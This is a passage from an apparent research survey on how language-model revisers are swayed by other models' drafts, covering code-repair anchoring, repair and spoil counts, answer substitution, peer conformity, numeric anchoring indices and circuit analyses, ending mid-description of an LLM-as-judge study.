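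### Why weak programs might do harm

Ning and colleagues attribute the harm on code to what they call artifact-level anchoring. A draft program already contains many choices, such as how to read the input, how to divide the work into functions and which data structures to use. They argue that the reviser edits within these choices instead of starting again, and so inherits their flaws. In one of their examples, the revised program kept the draft's fragile way of reading input. A multiple-choice draft constrains the reviser much less, because the reviser can discard the reasons and pick another letter.

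This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Real drafts lowered the score, but that does not establish that the revised programs resembled the drafts. Other causes could produce the same loss. A null draft includes a statement that it is unrelated to the task, which is in effect an instruction to write a new program. A complete program that looks reasonable could lead the model to stop checking too soon. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing each revised program with both the draft and the program that the reviser writes alone.

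*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) made a related comparison for small models that repair their own code. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, had up to eight more attempts at each short Python task they had failed. In one condition, the model received only the task again. In another, it also saw its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong, without details. When the prompt included the failed program, 33–68% of new attempts were nearly identical to the previous one, compared with 2–14% when it did not.

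The copying hurt the smallest model, which eventually solved 74.9% of the tasks from fresh attempts but 68.8% when it saw its failures. For the largest model, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. Verma also put solved programs for other tasks into the prompt, and these had no detectable effect, so prompt length is unlikely to be the cause. Across six configurations from two model families, the penalty was largest where the first attempts were worst. These results are consistent with anchoring to a bad program. But the models were small and saw their own programs, so the results are only indirect evidence that strong models anchor to other models' drafts.

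Zhang and Shrestha come closer to the right setting. In their code experiments, the reviser never produced a program identical to the draft when working alone, but it did on 21% of the tasks after reviewing the draft. Not all of this copying was a mistake, because some of those drafts were correct and the prompt told the reviser to keep correct drafts.

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 46.5% of a set of programming tasks from scratch, but repaired only 19.7% of faulty programs by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 17.3% of those by gpt-oss-20b. The gap is a poor measure of anchoring because the tasks on which a weaker model fails are likely to be harder than average. When GPT-5.2 also saw the results of tests on the faulty programs, its repair rates rose to 44.9% and 50.4%, so much of the difficulty may have been in finding the fault.

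### Strong drafts and weak revisers

Ning and colleagues also had the stronger model write the draft and the weaker one revise it. The content effect was then positive in every case, and significant in all but GPT-5-mini's drafts on HLE, only 18.0% of which were correct.

| Test | Draft model → reviser | Draft alone | Revised | With null draft | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5-mini → Gemini Flash Lite | 77.3 | 72.2 | 57.6 | +14.6 |
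| GPQA Diamond | Gemini Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 89.9 | 57.6 | 30.8 | +26.8 |
| HLE | GPT-5-mini → Gemini Flash Lite | 18.0 | 16.4 | 13.5 | +2.9 |
| HLE | Gemini Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 22.0 | 10.0 | +12.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5-mini → Gemini Flash Lite | 59.5 | 64.6 | 61.4 | +3.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemini Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 43.7 | 51.6 | 26.5 | +25.1 |

A positive content effect means that the draft's content helped the reviser, but the revision can still be worse than the draft. On both multiple-choice tests, every revised score was lower than the draft's score. Gemini Flash's drafts had 178 right answers on GPQA Diamond, but only 114 answers were right after GPT-4o-mini revised them. Here the reviser relied too little on the draft, which is the opposite of anchoring.

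On LiveCodeBench, the weak revisers improved on the drafts, but the strong models had written those drafts under the direct prompt, which limited their performance. With only an empty stub and no other help, Gemini Flash solved 86.0% of the problems, far more than GPT-4o-mini's 51.6%.

### Repairs and spoils

Percentages for the four conditions do not show how a revised score came about. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, use a simple count:

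final correct = draft correct + repairs − spoils.

A repair turns a wrong draft answer into a right one, and a spoil turns a right answer into a wrong one. The main example uses 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A model labeled Haiku-5-5 drafted the answers and got 786 right. Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini had each got 803 right when answering the same questions without a draft.

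| Reviser | Right alone | Draft right | Repairs | Spoils | Final right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4-5 | 803 | 786 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 786 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

Haiku-4-5 corrected slightly more errors than GPT-5.4-mini, but it also changed so many right answers to wrong ones that it finished with 24 fewer correct answers than the draft and 41 fewer than it got working alone. GPT-5.4-mini finished with 51 more correct answers than Haiku-4-5, entirely because it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The models' solo accuracy would not have shown which was the better reviser.

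The comparison with 803 has the same weakness as Ning and colleagues' x3. The solo and review prompts differed, and the revisers read a short justification along with each answer. Bui and Mai point out that the difference therefore compares two complete procedures and cannot isolate the effect of seeing the draft. The two revisers can be compared more directly because both read the same drafts. But the questions were chosen to divide models, and between 10% and 85% of a panel of 79 models had answered each one correctly.

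Equal totals can also result from different behavior. In a second experiment, a small local model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, checked figures calculated from 512 short tables. The original answers were right for 154 of them. When told to redo the calculation, the model corrected 79 wrong answers and spoiled 65 right ones. When told to check the definition of the statistic, it corrected 49 and spoiled 35. Both instructions led to 168 right answers, but the first changed 144 answers between right and wrong, compared with 84 for the second.

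The count of repairs and spoils should be read alongside the stronger model's results when it works alone, because the count divides questions only by whether the draft was right. In Zhang and Shrestha's code experiments, stronger revisers repaired the draft on 6.4% of tasks and spoiled it on 3.7%, a gain of 2.7 points over the drafts. On another 9.9% of tasks, the draft and the revision were both wrong, even though the reviser could have written a correct program alone. These failures count as neither repairs nor spoils, but they are the main reason that revision finished below the stronger model alone. They include cases of answer substitution, in which the reviser adopts the draft's specific wrong answer.

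### Newer models and hidden tests

The models in these studies are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger ones, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems and scored their solutions with hidden tests. The reviser could read the draft but not run it.

| Draft model | Reviser | Draft right | Repairs | Spoils | Final right |
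|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |

Claude solved 104 problems when revising GPT-5.5's drafts, 21 more than GPT-5.5 had solved in those drafts, and 106 when working alone. Claude's own ability is therefore enough to account for the whole improvement. The difference of two between Claude's scores is too small to show that seeing the drafts did harm.

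GPT-5.5's results also show that direct answers can be a misleading baseline. It solved 83 problems at the first attempt and 98 after reviewing its own programs, so its direct score understated what it could do without another model. Some repairs had little to do with solving the problem. In one case, Claude removed formatting marks that had prevented the test software from reading GPT-5.5's program. The choice of baseline also affects how well GPT-5.5 appears to revise Claude's programs. It solved 96 problems when revising them, 13 more than it solved directly but two fewer than when it reviewed its own, much weaker drafts. Xiang and colleagues noticed that its harmful revisions tended to replace a working design with a new one, though they did not count how often this happened.

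Those tasks were self-contained puzzles, whereas *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026) tested review on real software with GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The tasks were 12 past issues (reported bugs or requests) from five open-source projects on GitHub. One model wrote a patch, the other reviewed it, and the first then decided which comments to accept and could revise its work. Each model took each role twice on every issue, for 48 planned runs, of which 40 finished. The same hidden tests checked each patch before and after review. The same four patches passed both times, and the other 36 failed both times.

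The design gave review little chance to help. For nine of the 12 issues, the models received only the title, and none of those patches passed. The reviewer had a single turn, no tools and a tight limit on reply length. Earlier pilot runs had also used all 12 issues with these models. Eight runs stopped early, and five of those lost the result of the first test. With only four passing patches, cases where review broke a working patch would also have been hard to detect.

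No condition had the reviewer take over the task, but the models swapped roles, which allows a rough version of that comparison. Claude wrote all four passing patches, solving two of the issues on both attempts. It also reviewed GPT-6.1-Sol's patches for those issues, but none of GPT-6.1-Sol's patches passed, so Claude's reviews did not lead to a passing patch even on issues it could solve itself. Anchoring is only one possible reason, since Claude had tools and several turns when it wrote a patch, and GPT-6.1-Sol made the final changes when Claude was the reviewer.

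## How a draft's wrong answer replaces a right one

Identifying answer substitution requires the draft's answer, the reviser's own answer and the final answer to the same question. Gong and colleagues collected all three for 750 questions and five revisers. In their main comparison, only the draft changed, and the reviser always had enough evidence to answer the question.

### The experiment

The questions come from five benchmarks. BIRD (150 questions) asks for a database query, and the evidence is a description of the database. HotpotQA (200), MuSiQue (160) and 2WikiMultihopQA (120) need facts from several passages, and DROP (120) tests reading and simple calculation. GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts, each containing its reasoning and an answer. The answer was wrong in 13% of drafts on 2WikiMultihopQA and 61% on BIRD, with the other three benchmarks in between. The revisers were GPT-4o-mini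 itself, DeepSeek-v3.2, Kimi-k2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

The message value is the difference between a reviser's accuracy with the draft and its accuracy with a placeholder instead:

message value = accuracy with the draft shown − accuracy with the draft hidden.

Gong and colleagues also ran both versions without the evidence, and the drafts then helped a lot. On DROP, they raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 14.2% to 86.0% without the evidence, compared with 63.6% to 86.8% with it. A draft helps less when the reviser can find the answer itself, so a smaller gain is not a sign of anchoring, but a negative message value would be.

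Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out I. J. Good's 1967 proof of the principle behind this test, that free information cannot lower the expected value of a decision. Without the information, a person must pick one option that does best on average over everything the information might have revealed. With it, the person can pick the best option for each possible result. Let g(k, i) be the probability of result k times the expected value of option i given that result. Then

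Σₖ maxᵢ g(k, i) ≥ maxᵢ Σₖ g(k, i).

The left side is the value of deciding after the information arrives, and the right side is the value of deciding before it arrives. The left side can't be smaller, because a person can always choose the same option whatever the information shows.

Suppose a reviser assigns a 70% probability to answer A and 30% to answer B, and the drafter picks the right one 60% of the time. If the draft gives B, A is still more likely to be right (28% of all cases, against 18% for B). A sound reviser therefore keeps A whichever answer the draft gives and is right 70% of the time, the same as it would be alone, while a reviser that copies the draft is right 60% of the time. If the drafter were right 80% of the time, copying the draft would be better.

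The proof assumes that the decision-maker updates its beliefs correctly and then chooses the best option. It also uses the decision-maker's own probabilities, so a reviser that overrates the drafter can lose accuracy even if it reasons correctly from that estimate. Gong and colleagues' prompts didn't tell the reviser how accurate the drafter had been. A negative message value in their experiment means that the reviser gave the drafts too much weight, but it doesn't show why.

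### How often right answers turn wrong

Across the five revisers, a reviser could answer correctly from the evidence alone in 2,667 cases. In 297 of these (11.1%), it answered incorrectly once it had the draft. The highest rate was for Kimi-k2.6 on BIRD, which answered incorrectly in 24 of 75 such cases (32%).

Gong and colleagues then checked 82 such losses, which included every loss by four revisers on HotpotQA and by one on MuSiQue. In 77 of them (94%), the reviser gave the same wrong answer as the draft. The questions have open-ended answers, so if the drafts had merely confused the revisers, the new errors would rarely have matched the drafts' errors. Even if each question had only five plausible wrong answers, about 20% would match by chance.

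The 11.1% figure understates how often a wrong draft replaces a right answer, because the draft was right in many of the 2,667 cases. On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini wrote 58 queries correctly on its own but got 12 of them (21%) wrong when given a draft. In a separate count of the 92 questions with wrong drafts, it answered only 17 correctly without the draft, and it got 11 of those wrong with it. It got the other 75 wrong either way, so most of the errors it copied did not lower its score.

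The message value averaged −0.6 points over all five revisers and benchmarks (95% confidence interval −4.1 to +3.3), so on average the drafts made almost no difference. But adding up the published results by reviser reveals a split between weaker and stronger revisers. The last column weights each benchmark by its number of questions.

| Reviser | Right alone (of 750) | Turned wrong by the draft | Share | Average message value |
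|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 437 | 48 | 11.0% | +7.6 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 473 | 53 | 11.2% | +5.9 |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 555 | 83 | 15.0% | −6.1 |
| GLM-5 | 592 | 56 | 9.5% | −5.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 610 | 57 | 9.3% | −5.0 |

Revisers stronger than the drafter were not clearly less affected. GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus lost a slightly smaller share of their right answers than GPT-4o-mini did, but Kimi-k2.6 lost a larger share. All three also had less to gain, because they made fewer errors that a draft could fix. For them, a draft from GPT-4o-mini was usually worse than no draft. On the four benchmarks other than DROP, they gained a total of 56 right answers from the drafts and lost 181, while GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 together gained 146 and lost 93.

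Zhang and Shrestha found the same problem in their 48 pairs of open models. On questions that the reviser got right alone and the drafter got wrong, stronger revisers gave the right answer just 40% of the time after reading the draft, and weaker revisers 17%. One question was how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These numbers are the squares of the primes up to 31, so there are 11. Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 by itself, but when it reviewed Llama's solution, it wrote the correct limit of 31, repeated the list that stopped at 29, and answered 10.

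In their data, a large lead in ability did help stronger revisers keep more of these right answers. They kept 60% when they were at least 14 points more accurate than the drafting model, and 33% when the gap was smaller. When revisers lost a right answer, their new answer matched the draft's wrong one less often than in Gong and colleagues' audit, in 53% of cases for stronger revisers and 65% for weaker ones.

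### Which part of the draft matters

A reviser could lose accuracy after reading a draft for reasons other than the draft's answer. The draft might distract the reviser, the draft's label might lead it to defer, or it might change answers at random when it sees the question a second time. Gong and colleagues tested these possibilities one at a time.

They first had another model, Qwen3.7-Max, reverse the drafts' conclusions. It rewrote wrong drafts to reach the right answer and right drafts to reach a wrong one, while keeping the step-by-step format and most of the cited facts. In all 11 combinations of reviser and benchmark that they tested, corrected drafts raised accuracy and corrupted drafts lowered it. If drafts only distracted the reviser, the direction of the change would not have mattered. The table gives average scores, in percent, with GPT-4o-mini as the reviser.

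| Benchmark | Original draft | Questions | No draft | With original draft | With reversed draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | wrong | 70 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |
| MuSiQue | right | 90 | 68.2 | 90.3 | 50.9 |
| HotpotQA | wrong | 100 | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| HotpotQA | right | 100 | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | wrong | 16 | 17.1 | 18.5 | 64.5 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | right | 104 | 54.0 | 82.7 | 10.6 |

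The last row helps explain why GPT-4o-mini lost only one of its 67 right answers on 2WikiMultihopQA in the main experiment. Only 16 of the 120 original drafts were wrong, so the model had few bad drafts to resist. When Gong and colleagues corrupted the other 104, it scored 10.6, compared with 54.0 without a draft.

The rewritten drafts shared only 60–73% of their words with the originals, so the new reasoning, and not just the wrong answer, may have influenced the revisers. The few-word edits are a stricter test because they changed only the stated conclusion. With these edits, GPT-4o-mini lost 12 of 48 right answers on MuSiQue and 9 of 81 on HotpotQA, while DeepSeek-v3.2 lost 13 of 51 and 10 of 80. These four results were significant. The other five were not. Kimi-k2.6 lost 3 of 49 on MuSiQue and 2 of 83 on HotpotQA, and the three revisers together lost 1 of 113 on BIRD.

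BIRD is an exception, since natural wrong drafts did the most damage there. In a database task, a wrong final line may matter little if the analysis above it is correct and the reviser can rebuild the query from that analysis. This explanation would fit Ning and colleagues' idea that a program constrains its reviser through many small choices, but the experiment did not test it.

A model is more likely to adopt a wrong answer when a bad argument accompanies it. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B a short note naming a wrong option on multiple-choice questions that it otherwise almost never missed. Its error rate was 21.7% when the note came after the options, and 40.4% when a persuasive false argument followed the note.

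The next test relabeled the drafts on HotpotQA. The table covers questions that the drafter got wrong but the reviser could answer, and counts the right answers that turned wrong. The last row shows a version that kept the teammate label and added that the evidence takes precedence over the draft.

| What the reviser received | GPT-4o-mini (of 64) | DeepSeek-v3.2 (of 64) | Kimi-k2.6 (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
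| No draft | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Draft from a teammate | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Draft from an unverified tool | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| Draft with no source | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| Teammate's draft, with evidence to come first | 16 | 7 | 4 |

The labels made no significant difference, which is evidence that deference to a teammate was not the cause. The instruction to put the evidence first also had no detectable effect, though a test this small could miss a modest benefit, particularly for Kimi-k2.6. On MuSiQue, only 8 to 15 questions per reviser qualified, too few to draw conclusions from.

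These labels were all modest. When Ni attributed the wrong note to a professor or the session organizer, Qwen3.5-27B made more errors than when the note came from another participant. The increase was about 10 points when the note gave only an answer and about 25 when it also included the false argument. So a label that claims authority can matter, at least for that model, though a draft can also do harm without a label.

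To check whether a second look was responsible, Gong and colleagues used the same two-step review prompt in both conditions but replaced the draft with a placeholder in one. On HotpotQA questions with wrong drafts, GPT-4o-mini got 34 questions right only with the placeholder and 5 only with the draft. The counts were 9 and 0 for DeepSeek-v3.2. Kimi-k2.6's counts of 4 and 0 were too small for a firm result. If the changes were random, the two counts for each model would have been about equal. Zhang and Shrestha's revisers likewise kept over 90% of the right answers at issue when they reviewed their own solutions instead of the drafter's.

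Kimi-k2.6's susceptibility is less clear than the other models'. It lost 19 right answers on HotpotQA in the main experiment but only three or four in these controls when it received an ordinary teammate's draft. Gong and colleagues do not explain the difference, though the prompt's wording may contribute to it. Wrong drafts still did harm when the reviser had already answered the question, so they do not replace right answers merely because they come first.

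### Right evidence, wrong answer

A reviser can follow a wrong draft even when it cites relevant evidence. Gong and colleagues asked four models to reason step by step, then read their responses in the 112 cases where a natural wrong draft overturned a right answer. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 skipped the reasoning and gave a short answer in 76% and 87% of their cases. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Kimi-k2.6 did reason, and they cited relevant evidence in 97% and 100% of theirs. Two annotators separately classified the 60 DeepSeek and Kimi cases and agreed on 59.

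In one example, the question was which director is from the US, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter. The evidence describes Wang as a Hong Kong-born American and gives Richter's birthplace as Connecticut. Without a draft, DeepSeek-v3.2 answered Richter. When given a teammate's draft that chose Wang, it mentioned Richter's birthplace and wrote that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", but still answered Wang "for consistency."

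In other cases, the model interpreted the question in a way that would make the draft right. Asked for the spouse of the leading lady in *Gone With the Wind*, DeepSeek-v3.2 without a draft named Laurence Olivier, the husband of Vivien Leigh. When given a draft that answered Rhett Butler, it took the question to be about the character's marriage in the film. Kimi-k2.6 was asked to name the larger area whose most populated island is Tenerife. It quoted a passage that gives the right answer, Macaronesia, but followed the draft and chose the Canary Islands, calling them the "primary archipelagic grouping," a phrase that is not in the evidence.

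These cases make it unlikely that the two models overlooked the passages. But the annotators' category was broad enough to include the Birmingham City case, in which DeepSeek-v3.2 quoted one relevant match and left out the one that decided the question. The annotators could not reliably agree on which models had noticed a conflict and which had argued it away. A model's written explanation also does not necessarily show what determined its answer.

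Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably fix the problem. On MuSiQue, it helped Kimi-k2.6, which gave up 5 right answers instead of 10 among the 11 questions that could be compared directly. GPT-4o-mini gave up all nine of its right answers with or without reasoning. On HotpotQA, Gong and colleagues give two accounts of the results, neither of which shows a significant improvement. Their main text reports small improvements for two of four models and worse results for the other two. Their appendix reports changes of no more than two points for three models and an increase in GPT-5.4's rate from 15% to 32%.

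Reasoning worked much better against errors that experimenters had planted in the drafts. On HotpotQA, it reduced how often DeepSeek-v3.2 followed these errors from 45% to 9%, and how often Kimi-k2.6 did from 15% to 1%. A planted error may be easier to spot than one the drafter reached through plausible reasoning. If so, tests with planted errors will overstate how well reasoning protects against errors in real drafts.

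### Wrong drafts that help

A draft with a wrong answer can still contain most of what a reviser needs. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini revise MuSiQue drafts written by Kimi-k2.6, a stronger model. Kimi-k2.6 got 87 of the 160 questions wrong, but on those 87 its drafts still raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 10.5 points.

| Could the reviser answer alone? | Questions with wrong drafts | Message value |
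|---|---|---|
| Yes | 18 | −22.8 |
| No | 69 | +19.1 |
| All | 87 | +10.5 |

The wrong drafts did harm, as usual, on the 18 questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer, and the gain came from questions it could not answer. Kimi-k2.6's drafts contained about four times as much reasoning as GPT-4o-mini's, and Kimi-k2.6 often found the right people and passages before drawing the wrong conclusion. In 86% of the 22 cases where a wrong draft helped, the right answer appeared in the draft's reasoning.

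*Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in an aggregator that reads five drafts. The researchers removed one draft at a time and measured the change in the aggregator's chance of a right answer. In one problem about rolling metal, all five answers were wrong. One draft by Gemma-4-31B contained a formula that gives the right thickness, 7.00 mm, but its stated answer was 1.73 mm. The aggregator, also Gemma, was right in 13 of 40 trials with all five drafts and in none of 20 without the Gemma draft. When the researchers removed a different wrong draft instead, the aggregator was right in 19 of 20 trials.

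Because answers vary from run to run, 73 wrong drafts that had seemed helpful went through a second test. Of these, 34 helped again, and chance would account for an estimated 11 to 21 of those at most. In a separate check, wrong drafts that had originally seemed helpful raised accuracy by 20 points compared with neutral text of the same length, so the benefit did not come from the extra words alone.

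The evidence behind those figures is limited. Without one of the five benchmarks, the number of confirmed drafts no longer exceeded the most cautious estimate of the number expected by chance. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave only weak support, with 3 of 23 drafts confirmed. Yang and colleagues also could not identify the useful errors in advance. The selector they trained to do this did no better than removing a draft at random.

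### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) argues that wrong answers are generally more persuasive than right ones. The study tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model answered a question, read the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. The peers gave answer letters without reasons.

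In the comparison condition, three peers chose the right answer, the other three each chose a different wrong one, and models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, models abandoned 62.9%, an increase of 47.3 points. When all six peers were right, the share of wrong answers that models corrected rose by only 18.8 points, from 32.7% to 51.5%.

Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, and that an answer letter alone does little to help it solve them. Their comparison condition also biases the result, because the right answer already had more support in that condition than any other answer. Switching to unanimous right answers was therefore a smaller change than switching to unanimous wrong ones.

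The pattern also varied between models. The table gives the rates for the mixed group followed by the rates for a unanimous one.

| Model | Right answers abandoned: mixed → all wrong | Wrong answers corrected: mixed → all right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |

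Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong. For Mistral-7B, the increase was larger for corrections than for harmful changes. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of right answers lost to unanimous wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also reduced corrections by unanimous right peers from 52.7% to 32.5%, so the models were not better overall at telling right peers from wrong ones.

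Other studies have found less asymmetry. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 487 changes of answer in debates between models; 166 went from right to wrong and 146 from wrong to right. Gong and colleagues' drafts included reasons, and on the four benchmarks other than DROP, 56% of the drafts were right. On those four, unlike in Qu and colleagues' study, revisers who read a draft corrected a larger share of their wrong answers (202 of 966, or 21%) than they lost of their right ones (274 of 2,184, or 13%). Losses still outnumbered corrections because the revisers had started with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

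## Why a draft pulls the answer, and why longer reasoning and warnings often fail

Changing only a draft's stated conclusion can turn a right answer wrong, but that does not explain why the conclusion has so much influence. Experiments on drafts provide evidence about some of the several possible causes. Much of the evidence for the others comes from simpler tasks in which a model sees a number and then estimates a quantity.

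### Possible causes

The most general explanation is that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. A draft in the prompt can therefore make its own words more likely to appear again. For example, when Verma's small models repaired code, they produced far more near-copies of a failed program if it was in the prompt. This explanation predicts that a draft will have some influence, but not how much or on which questions.

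Nearly all the lost answers that Gong and colleagues checked matched the draft's wrong answer, which looks more like switching to the draft's answer than partly adjusting away from it. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people adjust too little from a starting value. If revisers did the same, their answers would fall somewhere between the draft's answer and their own, which is possible for a numerical estimate but not for a choice between two film directors.

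A draft may also lock in early choices that constrain everything after them. Ning and colleagues explain the losses on code this way, though they did not test the explanation directly.

The instruction to find errors or improve a text could also be a cause, because it implies that something is wrong. There is indirect evidence that models asked to find faults find too many. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Inflating minor issues was one of three weaknesses behind most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports that a number in the prompt can shift how many errors a model counts in a passage. A tendency to find too many faults might explain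 why revisers spoil good drafts. It does not explain why they adopt wrong answers, because Gong and colleagues' revisers lost far fewer right answers when the same review prompt contained a placeholder instead of the draft.

Finally, a reviser may treat the draft as evidence, which is sensible unless it gives the draft too much weight. Relabeling the draft made no detectable difference to Gong and colleagues' revisers, so if they were treating it as evidence, its source had little effect on how much weight they gave it.

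### Measuring the pull of a number

In a typical anchoring experiment, a model estimates the same quantity after a high anchor and after a low one. The anchoring index compares the gap between the two estimates with the gap between the two anchors. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used a version based on ratios:

index = ln(estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor).

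Jhang set the high anchor at 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor at the true value divided by 1.5. For a bridge 180 meters long, the anchors would be 270 and 120. If a model estimated 216 meters after the high anchor and 144 after the low one, its index would be

ln(216 ÷ 144) ÷ ln(270 ÷ 120) = 0.405 ÷ 0.811 = 0.5.

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. An older version uses plain differences instead of logarithms, which gives 72 ÷ 150 = 0.48 for the bridge. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) reports that people usually score between 0.4 and 0.6 on the older version.

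Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 and human editors to write 100 questions of two kinds. In 60, the tested model first says whether the answer is higher or lower than the anchor, then gives an estimate. In the other 40, the question follows an unrelated sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." They collected 100 responses per condition. A question of the first kind counted as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. A question of the second kind counted if the estimate changed significantly and by more than 20% on average. The table shows the share of questions that counted as anchored for some of the 11 models they tested.

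| Model | Comparison first | Unrelated number | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

Unrelated numbers had much less effect on the stronger models, but anchors that the model had to compare with the answer still worked on about a third of questions. Revising a draft is more like the second case, since the reviser has to consider whether the draft's answer is right. These percentages are weak evidence about questions in general, because the researchers chose ones that the models did not know. Their measure for unrelated numbers also counts any change in the answer, even away from the anchor.

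According to Jhang, the AnchorBench benchmark (Borjigin et al., COLM 2026) separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and tests several ways an anchor can enter a prompt. Plausible anchors are the better comparison for drafts because a draft's wrong answers are usually believable.

Sampled answers can hide small effects, so Valencia-Clavijo measured probabilities directly. He asked six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, questions such as what percentage of United Nations members are Asian countries. He calculated the probability each model gave to every whole percentage from 0 to 100, then took the average weighted by those probabilities. The anchors were 10 and 65, or another pair 55 points apart. The high anchor usually raised the average, though by very different amounts in different models.

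He also estimated how much the anchor itself contributed. He split each prompt into four parts, ran the model on all 16 combinations, and averaged the change in an answer's log-probability when the anchor was added. This average is called a Banzhaf value. In some models, the answers moved toward the high anchor even though its Banzhaf value did not increase. The results therefore confirm that a number in the prompt changes the probabilities of later text, but they do not consistently explain how.

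### What happens inside the models

Two studies looked for the effect in a model's internal calculations. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two versions of a prompt, such as one with an anchor and one without, and save the activations. They then rerun one version, replacing the activations at one location with those from the other version. If the answer shifts toward the other version's answer, that location carries information about the anchor.

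With this method, Huang and colleagues found that the anchor's influence was most visible in the early layers. They conclude that anchoring is shallow and suggest reducing it by adding more balanced information to the prompt. But an effect that appears in early layers is not necessarily weak or easy to remove, because every later layer builds on their output.

Owusu and colleagues examined the connections between parts of the model as well as the parts themselves. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice ones with nine options. In one, the right answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor, and the control prompt had a string of Xs in place of the number. For each prompt, they calculated

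m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor's option,

where the scores are the model's raw preferences before it converts them to probabilities. Anchors lowered m in all four models, two versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Patching every connection separately would take too long, so they ranked the connections using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in one place would alter m. A set of top-ranked connections is called a circuit. To test a circuit, they kept its activations from the control prompt and replaced all other activations with those from the anchored prompt. If m stayed near its control value, the circuit accounted for most of the anchor's effect. On a summary score where 1 is best, circuits made of connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, while circuits made of whole components scored 0.60 to 0.71. The pull thus seems to travel along particular routes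 through the network, and no single "biased" part explains it.

High and low anchors worked through largely the same connections, with about two-thirds of the top 5% in common. In Llama the important connections were mostly in earlier layers, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding, but in Qwen they were in the middle and later layers. Further training to follow instructions also changed which connections mattered most, so a repair designed for one version of a model might not work on another.

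These experiments used irrelevant numbers and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It is unknown whether a draft's wrong answer influences a model through the same mechanisms.

### Judges that see earlier scores

A judge that sees an earlier verdict is closer to a reviser, because the verdict concerns the same task. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all written by GPT-5.2 and of moderate to good quality. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave its attempt number and an earlier score. That score was a random number below 4, presented as genuine.

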